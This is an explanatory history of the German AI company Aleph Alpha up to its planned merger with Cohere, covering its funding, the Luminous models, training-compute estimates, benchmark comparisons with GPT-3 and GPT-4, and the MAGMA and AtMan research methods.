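# Aleph Alpha, from German frontier-model hopeful to merger with Cohere

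## Who Aleph Alpha and Cohere are, and the terms this history needs

Aleph Alpha is a German company that builds large language models, AI systems that produce text, and sells them to companies and public authorities. By early 2024 commentators were regularly calling it the German answer to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. On 16 September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company in the same business, announced that the two had signed an agreement to combine under the Cohere name, subject to approval by regulators. Both firms publicly call this a merger, but a person familiar with the deal told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, is buying Aleph Alpha (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

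### The companies

Jonas Andrulis, a former research and development manager at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, an AI specialist from the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in January 2019. According to Aleph Alpha's *About Us*, they wanted to build "the foundational technology for an era of strong AI". The big American laboratories had a similar goal, and Andrulis admitted that the comparison with OpenAI had given him "the odd sleepless night". Heidelberg, a university city of 160,000 people, was a less obvious location than Berlin or Munich, which had established startup scenes. *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base* (Lüber, 2024) attributes the choice partly to the nearby Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Andrulis had studied, and to other universities in the region where the company could recruit. Aleph Alpha's best-known models, the Luminous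 family, were for companies and administrations, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT in a browser.

That comparison had a lot to do with money. Bergen (2024) observed in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* that Aleph Alpha appeared to be one of the very few startups that had raised enough to build and support powerful models.

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, the same year Aleph Alpha was founded. Gomez had worked at Google, where he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Cohere sells language models under the name Command, along with search tools and a workplace platform called North, and it will install its software on a customer's own servers. It raised nearly $1 billion between 2021 and 2024. Its customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu,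 the banks RBC and TD and the accountancy firm PwC (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*). Cohere and Aleph Alpha have both long sought customers such as banks and ministries that hesitate to send their files to an American chatbot.

Schwarz Group, a company from Neckarsulm in south-western Germany that owns the grocery chains Lidl and Kaufland, now backs both companies. It holds shares in Aleph Alpha and is the lead investor in Cohere's latest funding round. Schwarz Group's *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports revenue of 185.6 billion euros and 604,000 employees. Lidl's stores took in 140.2 billion of that revenue, and the technology division, Schwarz Digits, brought in 2.2 billion, a little over 1%. Schwarz Digits runs STACKIT, a cloud service that rents out computing power from the group's own data centres. The 500 million euros that Schwarz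 has promised to Cohere's round is about what the group takes in on an average day. Revenue is not profit, but the comparison gives an idea of how small the sum is for Schwarz, even though it decides the fate of an AI startup.

### What it takes to train a model

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising files or writing code. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable in the world at a given time. GPT-3 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2020, but it is far behind today's most capable models.

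Such a model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Before text reaches the model, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text, say "Heidelberg lies on the river", and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program looks up the actual next token (here "Neckar", assuming it is a single token) and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave "Neckar" a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and shifts all the parameters slightly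 in those directions. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The model learns more than grammar this way, because good guesses about the next word in a legal commentary also depend on some knowledge of law.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller set of data for a particular use, for instance a few thousand well-written replies to citizens' enquiries. It usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs. A company can fine-tune another developer's foundation model if that developer has released it with open weights, meaning that it has published the parameters for others to download and run under a stated licence. The company can then sell a specialised German model without paying to pre-train its own.

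Why is pre-training so expensive? Each token has to pass through the parameters, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition along the way. A prediction therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Correcting the model takes about 4 more, since the program must trace the error back through the model's layers and also compute the change to each parameter. Together that makes 6, and hence the usual rule of thumb:

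training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years for this. Developers finish it in weeks by paying for hundreds or thousands of chips that run at the same time.

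Suppose that one chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. These round numbers are illustrative but plausible. Training GPT-3 would then take about 875,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.75 million, which a well-funded startup could probably afford. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text needs a hundred times the compute, which would cost $175 million at the same prices. That covers one successful run, but not failed runs, experiments, data or salaries.

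The rule is an approximation. It leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also measures only compute, and two developers can use the same amount to produce models of very different quality. Still, it can show whether two models required roughly similar amounts of compute.

The word "active" in the formula matters for a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. In GPT-3, every token passes through all the parameters, so all of them are active. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token, takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 10 billion, but running it still requires enough memory for all 100 billion.

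Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, because there is no correction step and only the 2 operations per active parameter remain. For GPT-3, that is still 350 billion operations for each token of an answer. A ministry that wants its model on-premises, meaning on its own servers instead of the supplier's cloud, has to buy hardware that can handle this load.

### What "sovereign AI" can mean

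Aleph Alpha and Cohere both sell what they call sovereign AI, which roughly means AI that a state or company can run under its own law and control. Definitions vary, however. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement of the planned merger, the companies promise customers control over their "AI stack" (the chain from the data centre through the model to the finished application) and the ability to govern it under local law. For Fortune (2026), sovereign AI also involves local companies that build powerful models of their own, local infrastructure and a fit with national priorities. The Canadian and German governments speak more broadly still, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions sovereign AI capacity alongside the aim of reducing "strategic technology dependencies".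 Soltys defines sovereign AI most narrowly, as an AI option that keeps customers' data in their own country.

It helps to break the phrase up into ownership, training and operation.

Ownership here means who holds the shares and which country's courts and ministers can give the company orders. Soltys counts Cohere and the French firm Mistral as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, and thinks this attracts buyers who do not want either country's government to have authority over their supplier. The merger changes Aleph Alpha's ownership more than anything else about it, since Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. The location of a company's headquarters does not show who owns it, as Cohere's own shareholders include the American chipmaker Nvidia.

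With training, the issue is who chose the data, whose machines ran the pre-training, and whether the people who could repeat it live in the country. A German agency that downloads an American or Chinese model with open weights can keep using its copy indefinitely. But if the developer stops publishing, the agency cannot make a successor, and it may never learn what went into the version it has.

Whoever operates a model controls the servers it runs on, sees the questions staff type into it, decides when to update it and can switch it off. On-premises installation gives the customer most of this control. Cohere also offers an isolated private section of a cloud, which keeps other customers out but leaves the machines with the cloud company, so it matters which company that is. The merging companies plan to run the models on STACKIT, which would put a German firm in that role.

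A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The agency with the downloaded Chinese model has excellent control over its operation but none over its ownership or training. A European startup that trains its own model but serves it from an American company's data centres controls the model's ownership and training but not its operation. All of these systems are likely to depend on foreign chips. Aleph Alpha's own data centre in Bavaria, for example, which opened in 2022, ran on Nvidia processors.

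The ambiguity matters commercially. In their announcement, the companies cite a McKinsey estimate that sovereign AI needs will account for nearly $600 billion of a yearly market of more than $1 trillion. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt can compete for much of that money if customers only require their data to stay in the country. Very few suppliers qualify if customers also insist on local ownership and local training, but the market for AI that meets those stricter requirements is probably a lot smaller.

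### Shares, grants and orders

Equity funding is money that investors pay a company in exchange for shares, which leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The company does not have to pay the money back and can usually spend it on whatever the business needs, including chips for a training run that may fail.

The size of the investors' share depends on the company's valuation, and press reports often mix up two figures. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation includes that investment. For Cohere's funding round of October 2026, Dina gives a valuation of $20.5 billion from Bloomberg and one of 35.7 billion Canadian dollars from Cohere itself. The first is pre-money. Adding the full $5 billion that Cohere hopes to raise gives $25.5 billion, which equals the 35.7 billion Canadian dollars. If the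 whole sum went into ordinary shares, the new investors would get just under a fifth of the company.

Investors can attach conditions to equity too. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in the same round, and Cohere made commitments as part of the deal. It plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. Schwarz Group's €500 million is harder to classify because the companies call it "structured financing", a loose term for custom arrangements that can combine features of loans and shares.

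The funder of a research grant gets no shares, so the founders keep their stake, but the money must normally be spent on a specified purpose. A company that receives 10 million euros to study how models explain their answers cannot simply move it to sales or to a bigger training run on another subject.

Purchase commitments are even further from available cash. A customer promises to buy, say, 10 million euros' worth of software and services over several years. The supplier has to build and deliver them first, and can spend only what remains after those costs on research. Investors still look closely at such orders because they show that somebody wants the product. They tend to ask for annual recurring revenue, the yearly income from current subscriptions and contracts, projected from a given date. Cohere reported that this figure grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September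 2026. Press reports had put its annualised revenue at $150 million in October 2025, so the new level may be around $400 million, if both numbers measure the same thing.

A company can add up the money from share sales, grants and orders and announce the total as an "investment". Although the total is correct, outsiders can't infer much from it about how large a model the company can afford to train. Aleph Alpha's half-billion-dollar round of November 2023 was a mix of this kind, and money for shares made up well under half of it.

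## 2019 to 2022, the founding and the Luminous models

### The founders and their plan for a European GPT-3

Jonas Andrulis had already started two AI companies when he founded Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach. He studied industrial engineering in Karlsruhe, wrote a thesis on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain events depend on one another) and became a consultant. According to *Jonas Andrulis*, a biography from Unternehmertag, one of his earlier companies made logistics software and the other improved the way people help to train and check deep-learning systems. He then managed AI research for three years in Apple's Special Projects Group in Cupertino, and later worked on research for Siri. The Org, a staff directory, also lists a spell at Deloitte, the consultancy that Weinbach came from. Weinbach appears mostly in the company's research, as a co-author of its 2021 MAGMA paper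 and a contact for its 2022 M-VADER paper.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, the year after Aleph Alpha's founding. Earlier language models usually needed fine-tuning for each new task, but GPT-3 could often manage with a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, takes its title from this ability. OpenAI did not publish the model's parameters and instead sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model on the supplier's servers and get text back. A German ministry that wanted to use GPT-3 would have had to send its documents to an American company, which left an opening for a European supplier.

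The founders pursued that opening with a plan to start with "a German GPT-3 for high security environments" and then expand to other EU countries, EU-Startups (2021) reported that January. Their larger aim was to "research, develop and operationalize European Artificial General Intelligence". AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, but Aleph Alpha's circle used the term loosely. The January announcement counted GPT-3 itself as a commercial AGI product. Six months later Klaus Hommels, whose venture fund Lakestar was about to invest, defined AGI as "non-domain specific autonomous systems delivering task performance beyond human capabilities". The company's aim could therefore mean either matching a product already on sale or building something that nobody had.

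### The first €28.3 million

Aleph Alpha raised €5.3 million in its seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares, from the German venture capital firms LEA Partners, 468 Capital and Cavalry Ventures. LEA and 468 had never before invested so much in a company at that stage. Aleph Alpha received the money in November 2020, according to UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021), but did not announce it until January 2021.

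The next funding round, the Series A, raised €23 million on 27 July 2021. Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners led it, and all three seed investors took part again. Münster (2021) reported in *23 million euros for Aleph Alpha* that Hommels joined the advisory board. All six backers were venture capital firms. The German industrial groups that later became the company's best-known shareholders were not yet involved.

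Aleph Alpha said it would spend the money on researchers, engineers and computing infrastructure inside the EU, where it could train models like GPT-3. It planned to sell models for text, images and "strategy" through its own API. Andrulis named GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as the examples to follow. The company also promised that whoever built an application on its models, rather than Aleph Alpha itself, would control the values the models expressed. The investors also talked about sovereignty. Andreas Unseld of UVC Partners wanted models that were globally competitive and "in line with European values".

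### MAGMA, or how to give pictures to a language model

The company's first widely noticed result came in December 2021. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) showed how to make an existing language model answer questions about pictures without retraining it. Three of the five authors worked at Aleph Alpha and the other two at Heidelberg University.

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and all its later layers work on these vectors. Those layers accept any vector of the right length, whether or not it came from a word, so the method has to turn a picture into vectors that the model can use.

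MAGMA first passes the picture through an image encoder, the visual half of OpenAI's CLIP system, which divides it into a 12 by 12 grid and produces a vector for each of the 144 cells. These vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so a second component, the image prefix, multiplies each one by a matrix that converts it to the right length. MAGMA then puts the converted vectors before the vectors for the user's text, and the language model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

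For the language model, the team used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and open weights. They froze it, meaning that none of its parameters changed during training. But a frozen model has never had to deal with pictures, and so they inserted small trainable modules called adapters between its parts. An adapter takes a vector h and computes

A(h) = h + λ · W_up · φ(W_down · h)

The matrix W_down compresses h to an eighth of its length, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_up expands the result back to full length. The adapter then scales this result by λ and adds it to the original h. Because of the compression, an adapter has far fewer parameters than the layer it sits beside.

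Training uses pairs of pictures and captions. The model receives a picture and the beginning of its caption and predicts the next token, with the same penalty as in ordinary pre-training. The training program traces the error back through the frozen GPT-J but adjusts only the image encoder, the image prefix and the adapters. This takes less compute than training the whole model. GPT-J also keeps everything it learned from text, and removing the adapters restores the original model. In one of the paper's examples, the team asked what had caused a mess on a carpet. MAGMA's answer was the dog for one photo and a spilled drink for another.

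Eichenberg and colleagues then fine-tuned MAGMA separately for a range of standard tests and compared it with the best earlier results they knew of:

| Test | Task | MAGMA | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| VQA 2.0 | General questions about pictures | 68.0 | 75.5 |
| GQA | Spatial and visual reasoning | 54.5 | 72.1 |
| VizWiz | Questions from visually impaired people | 35.4 | 54.7 |
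| COCO captions (CIDEr score) | Describing a picture | 91.2 | 143.3 |

MAGMA narrowly set a record on OKVQA but was well behind on other tests. This pattern makes sense, since OKVQA tests outside knowledge, which a frozen language model should be good at. Some of the gaps overstate MAGMA's weakness, because on several tests the strongest rival picked its answer from a fixed list, whereas MAGMA had to write one. MAGMA also trained on only about 0.2% as many picture-text pairs as SimVLM, the Google model that led on VQA 2.0.

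The adapters contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a trial run on pictures scraped from the web, the final adapter design scored 36.6% on VQA 2.0, against 36.4% with no adapters. The advantage grew when the prompt contained four worked examples (45.2% against 41.8%). Changing the training data had a much larger effect, with the score without examples reaching 60.0% after equally long training on the team's own mix of about 25 million pairs. Eichenberg and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the mix's practice questions from VQA 2.0 and similar tests. The mix did not include the actual test questions.

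MAGMA was good research for a company with a small budget, and Aleph Alpha released the code and a trained version for anyone to use. Among other limits, the model had trouble reasoning over several pictures at once. It also did little to show that Aleph Alpha could build a foundation model, because others had built both of its large components. GPT-J came from volunteers associated with the open research collective EleutherAI, and CLIP came from OpenAI.

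A year later the company reversed the direction with *M-VADER* (2022), which describes a system that takes text and images in any order, for instance a photo of an astronaut and one of a horse, and generates a new image that combines them. A 13-billion-parameter model from Aleph Alpha's own Luminous family, with MAGMA's additions, turns the input into vectors that steer the open image generator Stable Diffusion. A picture takes up 144 vectors and a caption only 10 to 20, so the picture tended to outweigh the text. The team solved this by reducing the weight the model gave to the image vectors, a technique similar to the one behind AtMan, the company's later method for explaining answers. The paper offers example images but no scores, so it is hard to tell how reliably the system worked.

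### Luminous and the data centre in Bayreuth

Luminous was the German counterpart to GPT-3 that the founders had promised. The first models came out in April 2022 and the largest in August, according to The Decoder's *A German AI startup just might have a GPT-4 competitor this year*. Luminous came in three sizes: Luminous-base with 13 billion parameters, Luminous-extended with 30 billion and Luminous-supreme with 70 billion. Customers could use the models through an API and a web page for testing prompts.

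The design largely follows GPT-3. The main difference is that Luminous tracks word order with rotary positional embeddings, as GPT-J does. These rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position, so that the calculation reflects how far apart two tokens are. Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks* describes the training data as a "curated multilingual corpus" in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, with about 400 billion tokens for the smallest model and 588 billion for the largest. The company sold Luminous mainly to Germans, but the paper does not break the corpus down by language, so the amount of German in it is unclear.

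The promised computing infrastructure also arrived in 2022, when Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for startups, and Andrulis opened a data centre named alpha ONE on 16 September. Its first partner was GovTech Campus Germany, an organisation where federal, state and local authorities try out new technology with startups. Aleph Alpha's *Alpha ONE opens* (2022) presents the data centre mainly as a place to develop AI for public administration. The ceremony was in Berlin, but TOP500's *Aleph Alpha*, an entry in the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, puts the hardware in Bayreuth.

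Aleph Alpha built its Alpha ONE data centre with the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It had 512 Nvidia A100 chips in 64 servers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI competitor Aleph Alpha launches Europe's fastest commercial AI data center*. Lutz Kirchner, who ran the company's technology, told Digitalisation World's *Accelerating Europe's multilingual AI revolution* that the data centre covered 200 square metres but performed like one of 2,000. In June 2022 it ranked 72nd in the TOP500 at 7.6 petaflops, or 7.6 million billion operations a second. That figure is for high-precision arithmetic. Training a language model uses less precise numbers, which these chips process much faster, so 50 petaflops is a more realistic estimate for training.

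Alpha ONE was an impressive machine for a startup that had announced less than €30 million in funding. As others built faster machines, it dropped to 104th place by November 2023 and to 181st by June 2025.

### What the comparison with GPT-3 showed

On 16 February 2023 Aleph Alpha published test results for Luminous. Its press release, *Luminous* (2023), said that a European model was for the first time "on par with the world's leading AI language models", with half the parameters. Andrulis said the team was "playing in the Champions League". A later version of the company's timeline, in *Get in touch with our Press Team*, listed Luminous as the first European model to beat GPT-3.

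Aleph Alpha ran the tests on Luminous and GPT-3 itself, with free software from EleutherAI. For two other large models, BLOOM from the research project BigScience and OPT from Meta, it took existing results from the same software. In most of the tests, the models did not write anything. The software gave a model a question together with each possible answer, measured how probable the model found each one, and counted the most probable as its choice. The average scores over 16 core tasks were:

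| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 175 billion | 53.7 |
| Luminous-supreme | 70 billion | 53.4 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 52.2 |
| Luminous-extended | 30 billion | 51.1 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 49.3 |
| Luminous-base | 13 billion | 47.6 |

So Luminous-supreme was about level with GPT-3, but very slightly behind. The claim that it beat GPT-3 probably rests on a longer list of 28 tasks, where Luminous-supreme averaged 49.3 and GPT-3 48.7. That lead comes entirely from one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where Luminous-supreme scored 65.4 and GPT-3 39.5. Averaged over the other 27 tasks, GPT-3 was ahead by about 0.4 points. A program that always answered "yes" would get about two thirds right on the sentence task, so 65.4 is not a good score.

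Several other tasks have the same problem. In one, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Luminous-supreme scored 43.3, below the 50 expected from guessing. In another, with three possible answers, it scored 33.7, which is about chance. Such results add noise to an average and reveal very little about ability. The tasks where the models did much better than chance, such as simple science questions (76.9 for Luminous-supreme, 76.5 for GPT-3), are better evidence, and they support the claim that the two models were roughly equal.

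Luminous could also learn from examples in the prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. With five examples, Luminous-supreme's average on the core tasks rose from 53.4 to 56.5. The smaller Luminous-extended reached 53.1 with five examples, almost matching Luminous-supreme without any, which was probably more useful for a customer paying for its own servers to know than the ranking.

However, Aleph Alpha chose the tasks, and the tests were all in English. They could not show whether Luminous was better than GPT-3 at German administrative prose, which was one of the main reasons to buy it.

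The bigger objection is that the comparison used the original GPT-3 from 2020. OpenAI had since released text-davinci-003, which it had trained further with human feedback, and ChatGPT had been public for over two months. Google's PaLM had outperformed the original GPT-3 on nearly every test in April 2022, the month Luminous first appeared. The Decoder was right to point all this out at the time, and to note that no other European company or public project had built a model as strong. Luminous matched the world's best model from nearly three years earlier.

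### When the gap in computing power opened

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives a way to check this against something other than test scores. Aleph Alpha disclosed both numbers for Luminous-supreme, and every token passes through all of its parameters:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5.88 × 10^11) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The GPT-3 paper reports 3.14 × 10^23 operations for training its largest model, so Aleph Alpha used about four fifths as much computation. The reduction was modest because Aleph Alpha trained Luminous-supreme, which has 40% of GPT-3's parameters, on almost twice as much text. The larger reduction is in running the model, which clarifies what the company meant by "twice the efficiency". Each token of an answer takes about 140 billion operations instead of 350 billion, which matters a lot to customers who want to run the model on-premises.

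*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, lists the training compute of several large models. One of them, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters, the same number as Luminous-supreme, but was trained on more than twice as much text. OpenAI has not published the number of parameters or training tokens for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated GPT-4's training compute from the probable hardware and length of training, and marks the figure as imprecise.

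| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Luminous-supreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 times |
| Chinchilla | Google DeepMind | March 2022 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 2.3 times |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10 times |
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022 (end of training) | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 85 times |

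The gap was already tenfold when the first Luminous models came out, and by August it was far wider. Luminous-supreme became available that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of GPT-4's training to the same month. Outsiders could not know this, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. When Aleph Alpha announced that it had closed the gap, GPT-4, its strongest competitor, had been finished for six months. Even if Epoch AI's estimate is three times too high, GPT-4 took nearly thirty times as much compute as Luminous-supreme.

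Aleph Alpha had too little computing power and money to train a model like GPT-4. At 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, the illustrative rate from the introduction, alpha ONE's 512 chips could have trained Luminous-supreme in about eight weeks, but GPT-4 would have taken them 13 years. At $2 an hour per chip, training would have cost about $1.4 million for Luminous-supreme and $117 million for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is more than three times what Aleph Alpha had raised in its seed round and Series A combined. Better engineering could have narrowed this 85-fold difference somewhat, but could not have closed it.

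Aleph Alpha planned a larger model, Luminous-World, with 300 billion parameters. In February 2023 the company said it was in testing and would come out later that year. The Decoder expected it to compete directly with GPT-4, but this was unlikely from the start. Training it on the same amount of text as Luminous-supreme would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of PaLM's compute and about a twentieth of GPT-4's. To match GPT-4's compute, Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on nearly 12 trillion tokens, twenty times the text it had used for Luminous-supreme. Pharia-1, which succeeded Luminous in 2024, was much smaller.

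## 2022 and 2023, explained answers and the first government users

On 13 April 2023 Aleph Alpha added a function to Luminous that shows which passages of a source document led to an answer and which contradict it. Traceable answers gave customers a reason to choose Luminous over stronger models such as GPT-4.

### Who wants an answer they can trace

The function was for people who have to justify their decisions. A clerk in a housing office, for example, might ask a language model whether an applicant qualifies for a subsidy. The applicant can appeal, so the clerk needs to know which rule applies. She also has to check the answer, because language models sometimes hallucinate, or produce false statements that sound plausible. A pointer to the right paragraph saves her much of this work, while raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% saves little because she still can't tell which answers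 are wrong.

Aleph Alpha (2023) said the function would open law, healthcare and banking to generative AI. It cited a 2022 survey by the German digital association Bitkom, in which around half of the companies worried that they would not understand an AI system's results. Aleph Alpha also expected the EU's AI Act, which was not yet final, to require traceability. Andrulis added that an assistant could be limited to a customer's own verified documents and could withhold any answer without a matching source.

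This fitted the way Aleph Alpha had presented itself from the start. Fortune lists transparency, autonomy and regulatory compliance among the "European values" in the company's pitch. Some partners found the pitch persuasive. In June 2023 Hewlett Packard Enterprise chose Luminous for its first private cloud service for AI, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2023) later cited the risks of hallucination, bias and leaks of confidential data as reasons for the choice. By then it was an investor in Aleph Alpha and the builder of its data centre, so its praise is weak evidence that the model was good.

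Austria's Federal Computing Center, which runs IT for the federal government, was interested too. At a legal technology event in 2023, its speaker presented a virtual assistant that would answer questions, provide forms and help prepare decisions. He said it was working well, according to Durner's *Aleph Alpha at the Federal Computing Center*.

### How AtMan works

The new function builds on AtMan, a method whose name is short for "attention manipulation". Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues developed it at Aleph Alpha with researchers from the Technical University of Darmstadt and other German institutes (*AtMan*, 2023). The idea is that if a word matters to an answer, reducing the model's attention to that word should make the answer less likely.

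Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a score for every token up to that point. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%, and the model mixes the tokens' information in those proportions:

H = Q · Kᵀ / √d

O = softmax(H) · V

The model computes two sets of vectors, Q and K, from the tokens. Their products, scaled by the vector length d, are the scores H. V holds the information to be mixed, and O is the result.

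To suppress a token, AtMan multiplies all the scores for that token by 1 − f. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ben" has a score of 1, "eat" 2 and "burgers" 4. Softmax gives them 4%, 11% and 84% of the attention. If AtMan cuts the score for "burgers" to 0.4, the shares become 23%, 64% and 13%. The model still receives the word but uses it much less. AtMan does this in every layer because suppressing a token in only one layer worked less well.

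The method then measures how much the change hurts the answer. It uses the penalty from pre-training, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability:

importance of token i = penalty with token i suppressed − original penalty

If the answer has several tokens, AtMan averages their penalties. It repeats the calculation for every input token and shows the results as a map, with the most important tokens in the strongest colour.

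In the paper's example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer is "fries". With the full input, the model gives "fries" a probability of about 18%, which is a penalty of 1.72. AtMan then suppresses each word in turn and runs the model again. Suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect by far, raising the penalty to 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million. The finished map therefore highlights "burgers" as the reason for "fries".

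Deiseroth and colleagues tried hiding tokens completely, but this produced worse maps than reducing their attention scores. AtMan reduces scores by multiplication, which moves negative scores up towards zero, so those tokens can gain attention instead of losing it. The team also tried subtracting a fixed amount, which avoids this problem. This slightly improved the maps when AtMan suppressed single tokens, but slightly worsened them when combined with the extra step that pictures need.

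Pictures need an extra step because they contain so much repetition. MAGMA, the company's image-reading model, divides a picture into 144 cells, and a panda may fill dozens of them. If AtMan suppresses one cell, the model can still recognise the panda from the rest. AtMan therefore compares the vectors of all the cells and also suppresses those that resemble the chosen one. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Cells with a similarity below 0.7 keep their full scores. The others keep a fraction equal to 1 − 0.9 × similarity, so a cell with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28%.

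### AtMan against gradient-based methods

Most rival methods were gradient-based. They work backward through the model's layers, as in training, to calculate how sensitive an answer is to each part of the input. This needs only one backward pass, but the chip has to keep every layer's intermediate results in memory.

Deiseroth and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks for which people had already marked the right part of the input. The first was SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about short texts, each with the answer marked in the text. The second used 27,871 photos from OpenImages with the outlines of objects marked. The team scored each method by its precision, the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the marked area:

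| Method | Precision on texts | Precision on photos |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input × Gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Grad-CAM | not applicable | 55.2 |

AtMan came first on both tasks. On texts, it led by only one point over the method by Chefer and colleagues, which is designed for transformers and did slightly better at covering the whole marked answer. Its lead on photos was larger, but the scores there are less impressive because the marked object filled 56% of the average photo, so a map that coloured every cell equally would score about 56. Grad-CAM did no better, and AtMan beat it by less than ten points. AtMan's 73.7 on texts is a stronger result, since the marked answer was about 3 tokens out of 153 and an even map would score only about 2.

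AtMan's memory savings probably mattered more to Aleph Alpha than its precision, because a company that wants to explain every answer to paying customers can't easily double its hardware. On an Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, AtMan used about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model. The method by Chefer and colleagues used more than twice as much and could not handle a model with 34 billion parameters.

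AtMan is slower, however, because it runs the model once for each token it tests. Explaining a photo took one to three seconds of computing, about ten times as long as with the method by Chefer and colleagues. LIME and SHAP, two older methods that also change the input, would have needed several hundred thousand runs.

For documents, the team reduced the number of runs by suppressing whole phrases instead of single tokens. In a test close to what a clerk would need from the finished product, they split an employment contract of around 500 tokens into about 50 pieces and asked the model questions. When they asked about the hourly pay, AtMan highlighted the clause with the $10 wage. When they asked which country the contract was based on, it highlighted the passage that mentions the laws of Michigan. When they asked how many wheels a bike has, it did not present any clause as the source.

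### What an importance map cannot prove

The Michigan example also shows the limits of the method. The model had to draw on its parameters, not the contract, for the fact that Michigan is in the United States. The map marks the passage that the answer depended on but leaves out the step from the state to the country, so it might have looked the same if the model had wrongly placed Michigan in Canada.

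A map can also miss evidence. If a contract states the wage twice, the model can still read it from one clause while AtMan suppresses the other, so both may appear unimportant. The similarity step that solves this for pictures may help less when the two clauses are worded differently.

The test results also need careful interpretation, because Deiseroth and colleagues deliberately chose tasks about "obvious facts", for which people agree on where the answer is. A high score means that the model relied on the words a person would have picked, but it does not show how the model used them. On a sample of 10,000 harder questions about pictures, AtMan's precision fell to 52.4, compared with 33.3 for Integrated Gradients. Sometimes the useful map was attached to a word other than the answer. When the model counted two animals in a picture, the map that highlighted them belonged to the word "animals"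 in the text, not to the answer "two", so a user would have had to know where to look.

Larger models did not produce clearer maps either. Precision on photos fell from 65.5 with a 6-billion-parameter version of MAGMA to 63.6 with a 30-billion version, even though the larger model was better at answering questions about pictures. The paper ends by calling "what an explanation is" a "rather undefined question" and makes the more modest claim that AtMan faithfully shows which input changes the output, even where this differs from what people expect.

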